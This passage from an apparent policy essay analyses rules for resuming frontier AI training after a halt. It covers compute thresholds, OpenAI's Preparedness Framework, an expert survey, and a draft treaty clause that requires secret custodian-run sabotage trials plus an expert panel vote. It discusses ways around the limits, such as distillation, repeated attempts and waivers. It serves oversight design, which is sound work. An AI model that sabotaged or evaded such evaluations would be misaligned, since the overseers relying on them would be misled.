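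Officials can therefore override the threshold in both directions, which makes sense when a mistake means some unnecessary paperwork or a late safety test. The EU's arrangement would be a poor model for a floor on restarting training, because a developer that failed the sabotage evaluation could argue that its case was exceptional. The power to designate models below the threshold is more useful, because 10²⁴ FLOP is a guess and a smaller run could be dangerous.

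### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI uses numbers mainly to inform judgment. The company sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group. The company's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms. If no result crosses its threshold, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability. It can also find that the model has the capability, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts.

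The group weighs all the evidence, including how sound the evaluations were, so it doesn't have to find a model dangerous because of a high score. If it does find the model dangerous, it reads a second report on the proposed safeguards. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate.

But the group only advises. OpenAI says its leaders can decide without the group, because the group has no power to "filibuster", though the board can reverse their decision. In the designs above, by contrast, either the score or the panel can stop a restart.

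Under the framework, OpenAI is also supposed to stop developing a model that reaches the "critical" level in a category until the company has specified safeguards good enough for that level. One trigger is partly numerical. It applies if AI brings about a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for instance in four weeks, and keeps up that pace for several months. The condition for resuming development is not numerical, and OpenAI hadn't written it as of April 2025, so the company would have to decide which safeguards were good enough while a particular model was on hold. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or reached the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

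OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on the computation thresholds in any law, which the company covers in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. A model trained with too little computation to meet a legal threshold can therefore still go to the advisory group.

### A computation limit that experts can lift

One informal proposal for regulating training uses two limits on computation. Above the lower limit, government or international inspectors would monitor the run and could pause it at any time, and the developer could appeal. Above the higher limit, training would be illegal unless a supermajority of an expert board found its safety mechanisms convincing and representatives of all the parties to the agreement consented.

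That last condition gives every state a veto, so a state opposed to any restart could block one without persuading any experts. If each of ten states independently consents to a safe run 95% of the time, all ten consent only about 60% of the time.

The method of counting is better because a run's total would include the computation behind any model that it builds on or that helped generate its training data. If a developer used a 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP model to train a small copy for 10²² FLOP, the copy would count as slightly more than 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This would stop developers from using distillation to get around a limit on single runs.

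Both limits would rise slightly every day, to avoid a sudden jump in capability when a pause ends. An increase of 0.19% a day doubles a limit in a year and multiplies it by ten in a little over three years. But the limits would rise whether or not anyone had learned how to train safely. If training also became three times as efficient each year, developers could do the equivalent of six times as much within the limit after one year. The proposal would therefore let a neutral expert board lower the limits quickly after a discovery that makes training more efficient.

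### What 166 experts thought thresholds were for

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They invited 379 people, and the 166 who took part came from universities, governments, companies and civil society.

The experts strongly opposed letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly opposed leaving this to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels of many stakeholders (1.08), including academics and people affected by the risks. They were neutral about governments and companies setting thresholds together (−0.03).

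They also wanted different types of threshold to do different jobs.

| Type of threshold | Use | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Find systems that need more scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Capability | Show when a system needs more safeguards | 1.21 |
| Capability | Decide whether to pause development | 0.50 |
| Red line, a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards | Decide whether to pause development | 0.93 |
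| Estimated risk | Prompt further scrutiny before deployment | 1.49 |

The experts agreed that training computation shouldn't by itself determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk (1.20). Respondents from companies slightly opposed using it to select systems for scrutiny (−0.17), while other respondents favoured this (0.79). Support for numerical thresholds at all was moderate (0.62), and almost a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed. Support was much stronger for ensuring that outsiders could verify a threshold (1.56).

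These answers fit a hybrid test fairly well, but they are weak evidence for one. The questions were mostly about when to add precautions and hardly addressed when to end a halt. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that a survey full of questions about thresholds may have suggested that thresholds are a good idea.

### How a combined test could fail

People may start to treat the floor as sufficient. Once a developer can announce that its model has passed, experts who refuse a restart will look obstructive. If this pressure leads them to approve 60% rather than 20% of the unsafe systems that pass, the rate of wrongful resumption rises from 4% to 12%.

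The treaty could reduce the pressure by having the panel and the custodian work at the same time, with the custodian keeping the score sealed until each specialist had given a private first estimate of the risk. The panel would then spend time on models that turn out to have failed. In the earlier example of 100 applications, it would review 24 such models, at a cost of $8 million each, or $192 million in total. If sealing the score brought the panel's approval rate for unsafe systems that pass back down to 20%, it would prevent 1.6 wrongful resumptions. At $10 billion each, that would avoid $16 billion in losses, far more than the added reviews would cost.

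Repeated attempts can keep the combined test from halting training permanently, which is a second worry about it. A safe system with a 72% chance of passing each time will pass within three attempts 98% of the time, if the attempts are independent. The unsafe system's chance also rises, from 4% to about 12%, so the panel should see the results of every earlier attempt. Reapplying doesn't help if the refusals have a lasting cause, such as three specialists who would refuse any run, because three of the nine members are enough to block the seven votes needed. Appointing members for fixed terms and publishing dissents would help to expose such a bloc, but no voting rule can protect against parties that never want the halt to end.

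The opposite danger is that the panel grants too many exceptions. If it can waive the floor whenever it likes, the floor has no effect, and wrongful resumption returns to the panel's own 20%. Even a rarely used waiver is a poor trade-off. If the panel waives the floor for one in ten of the systems that fail it but that the panel would otherwise approve, wrongful resumption rises from 4% to 5.6%, while wrongful delay falls only from 28% to 27.2%.

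A rival's behaviour is a tempting reason for an exception. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if another laboratory had already released a similar one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions for lowering its requirements. The company would first confirm that the situation had changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the overall risk didn't rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. These limits are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and a competitor's recklessness doesn't show that a developer's own model is safe. If one state breaks a halt, the others may have good reasons to leave the treaty. They should do so through its withdrawal article, not through a waiver that falsely treats their models as having passed.

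### The running example as a hybrid

A combined clause might read:

> No Party may resume training above 10²⁴ FLOP without a permit, and this total includes the computation used to train any model that the run builds on or learns from. The Party's most capable existing model must complete 4,800 different sabotage trials and fail no more than one, and nobody may waive this requirement. An independent Custodian shall write the trials and keep them secret. If auditors who don't know the results find a faulty trial, the Custodian shall replace it for every Party. The Party must also submit a safety case and give the Panel its training data, monitoring records and reports of internal use. Each Panel member shall estimate the risk before seeing the result of the trials. The Panel shall grant a permit if the model has passed and at least seven of its nine members find that the run has less than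 a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe. A pass is not by itself a reason to approve. The Panel shall publish its reasons and any dissents within 90 days. If fewer than seven members agree by then, the halt continues, and the Party may apply again after six months. The first permit shall allow a run of up to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each later permit may at most triple the limit, and requires new trials on the model that the previous permit produced.

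Paragraph 1 uses computation only to decide which runs need a permit. A state can check the total by counting, and including earlier models in that total makes distillation less useful for getting around the limit.

Paragraph 2 sets the floor by excluding models that fail more than about once in 1,000 trials. Testing can identify such models well, but the floor does not cover much rarer failures. The ban on waivers keeps the floor in place when everyone is impatient to restart, and the Custodian can still replace faulty trials through the audits.

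Paragraph 3 is meant to make the panel's mistakes differ from the benchmark's. It requires evidence from training and ordinary use, and estimates that the score can't have influenced. The fuller panel clause's rules on membership and conflicts of interest would still apply.

The limit in paragraph 4 is 0.2%, not the earlier 1%, because developers will need several permits. A developer that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and triples its compute with each permit would need five permits to pass 10²⁶, and five runs at just under 1% each would carry a combined risk of up to 4.9%. At 0.2% each, the total stays at about 1%. Nobody can show that specialists can distinguish 0.2% from 1%, so the figure mainly sets how cautious they should be. They will have to find support for it in the safety case, since 4,800 trials can't provide it.

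Paragraph 5 limits how far the panel has to extrapolate. Each new run is at most three times as large as any the panel has already seen under the treaty, whereas a single step from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP would require it to judge a run 100 times as large. A dangerous ability could still appear within one step. The stages also take time. At the 28% refusal rate from the example, a developer whose models were safe throughout would expect about two wrongful refusals before completing all five stages, and would lose roughly a year waiting to reapply.
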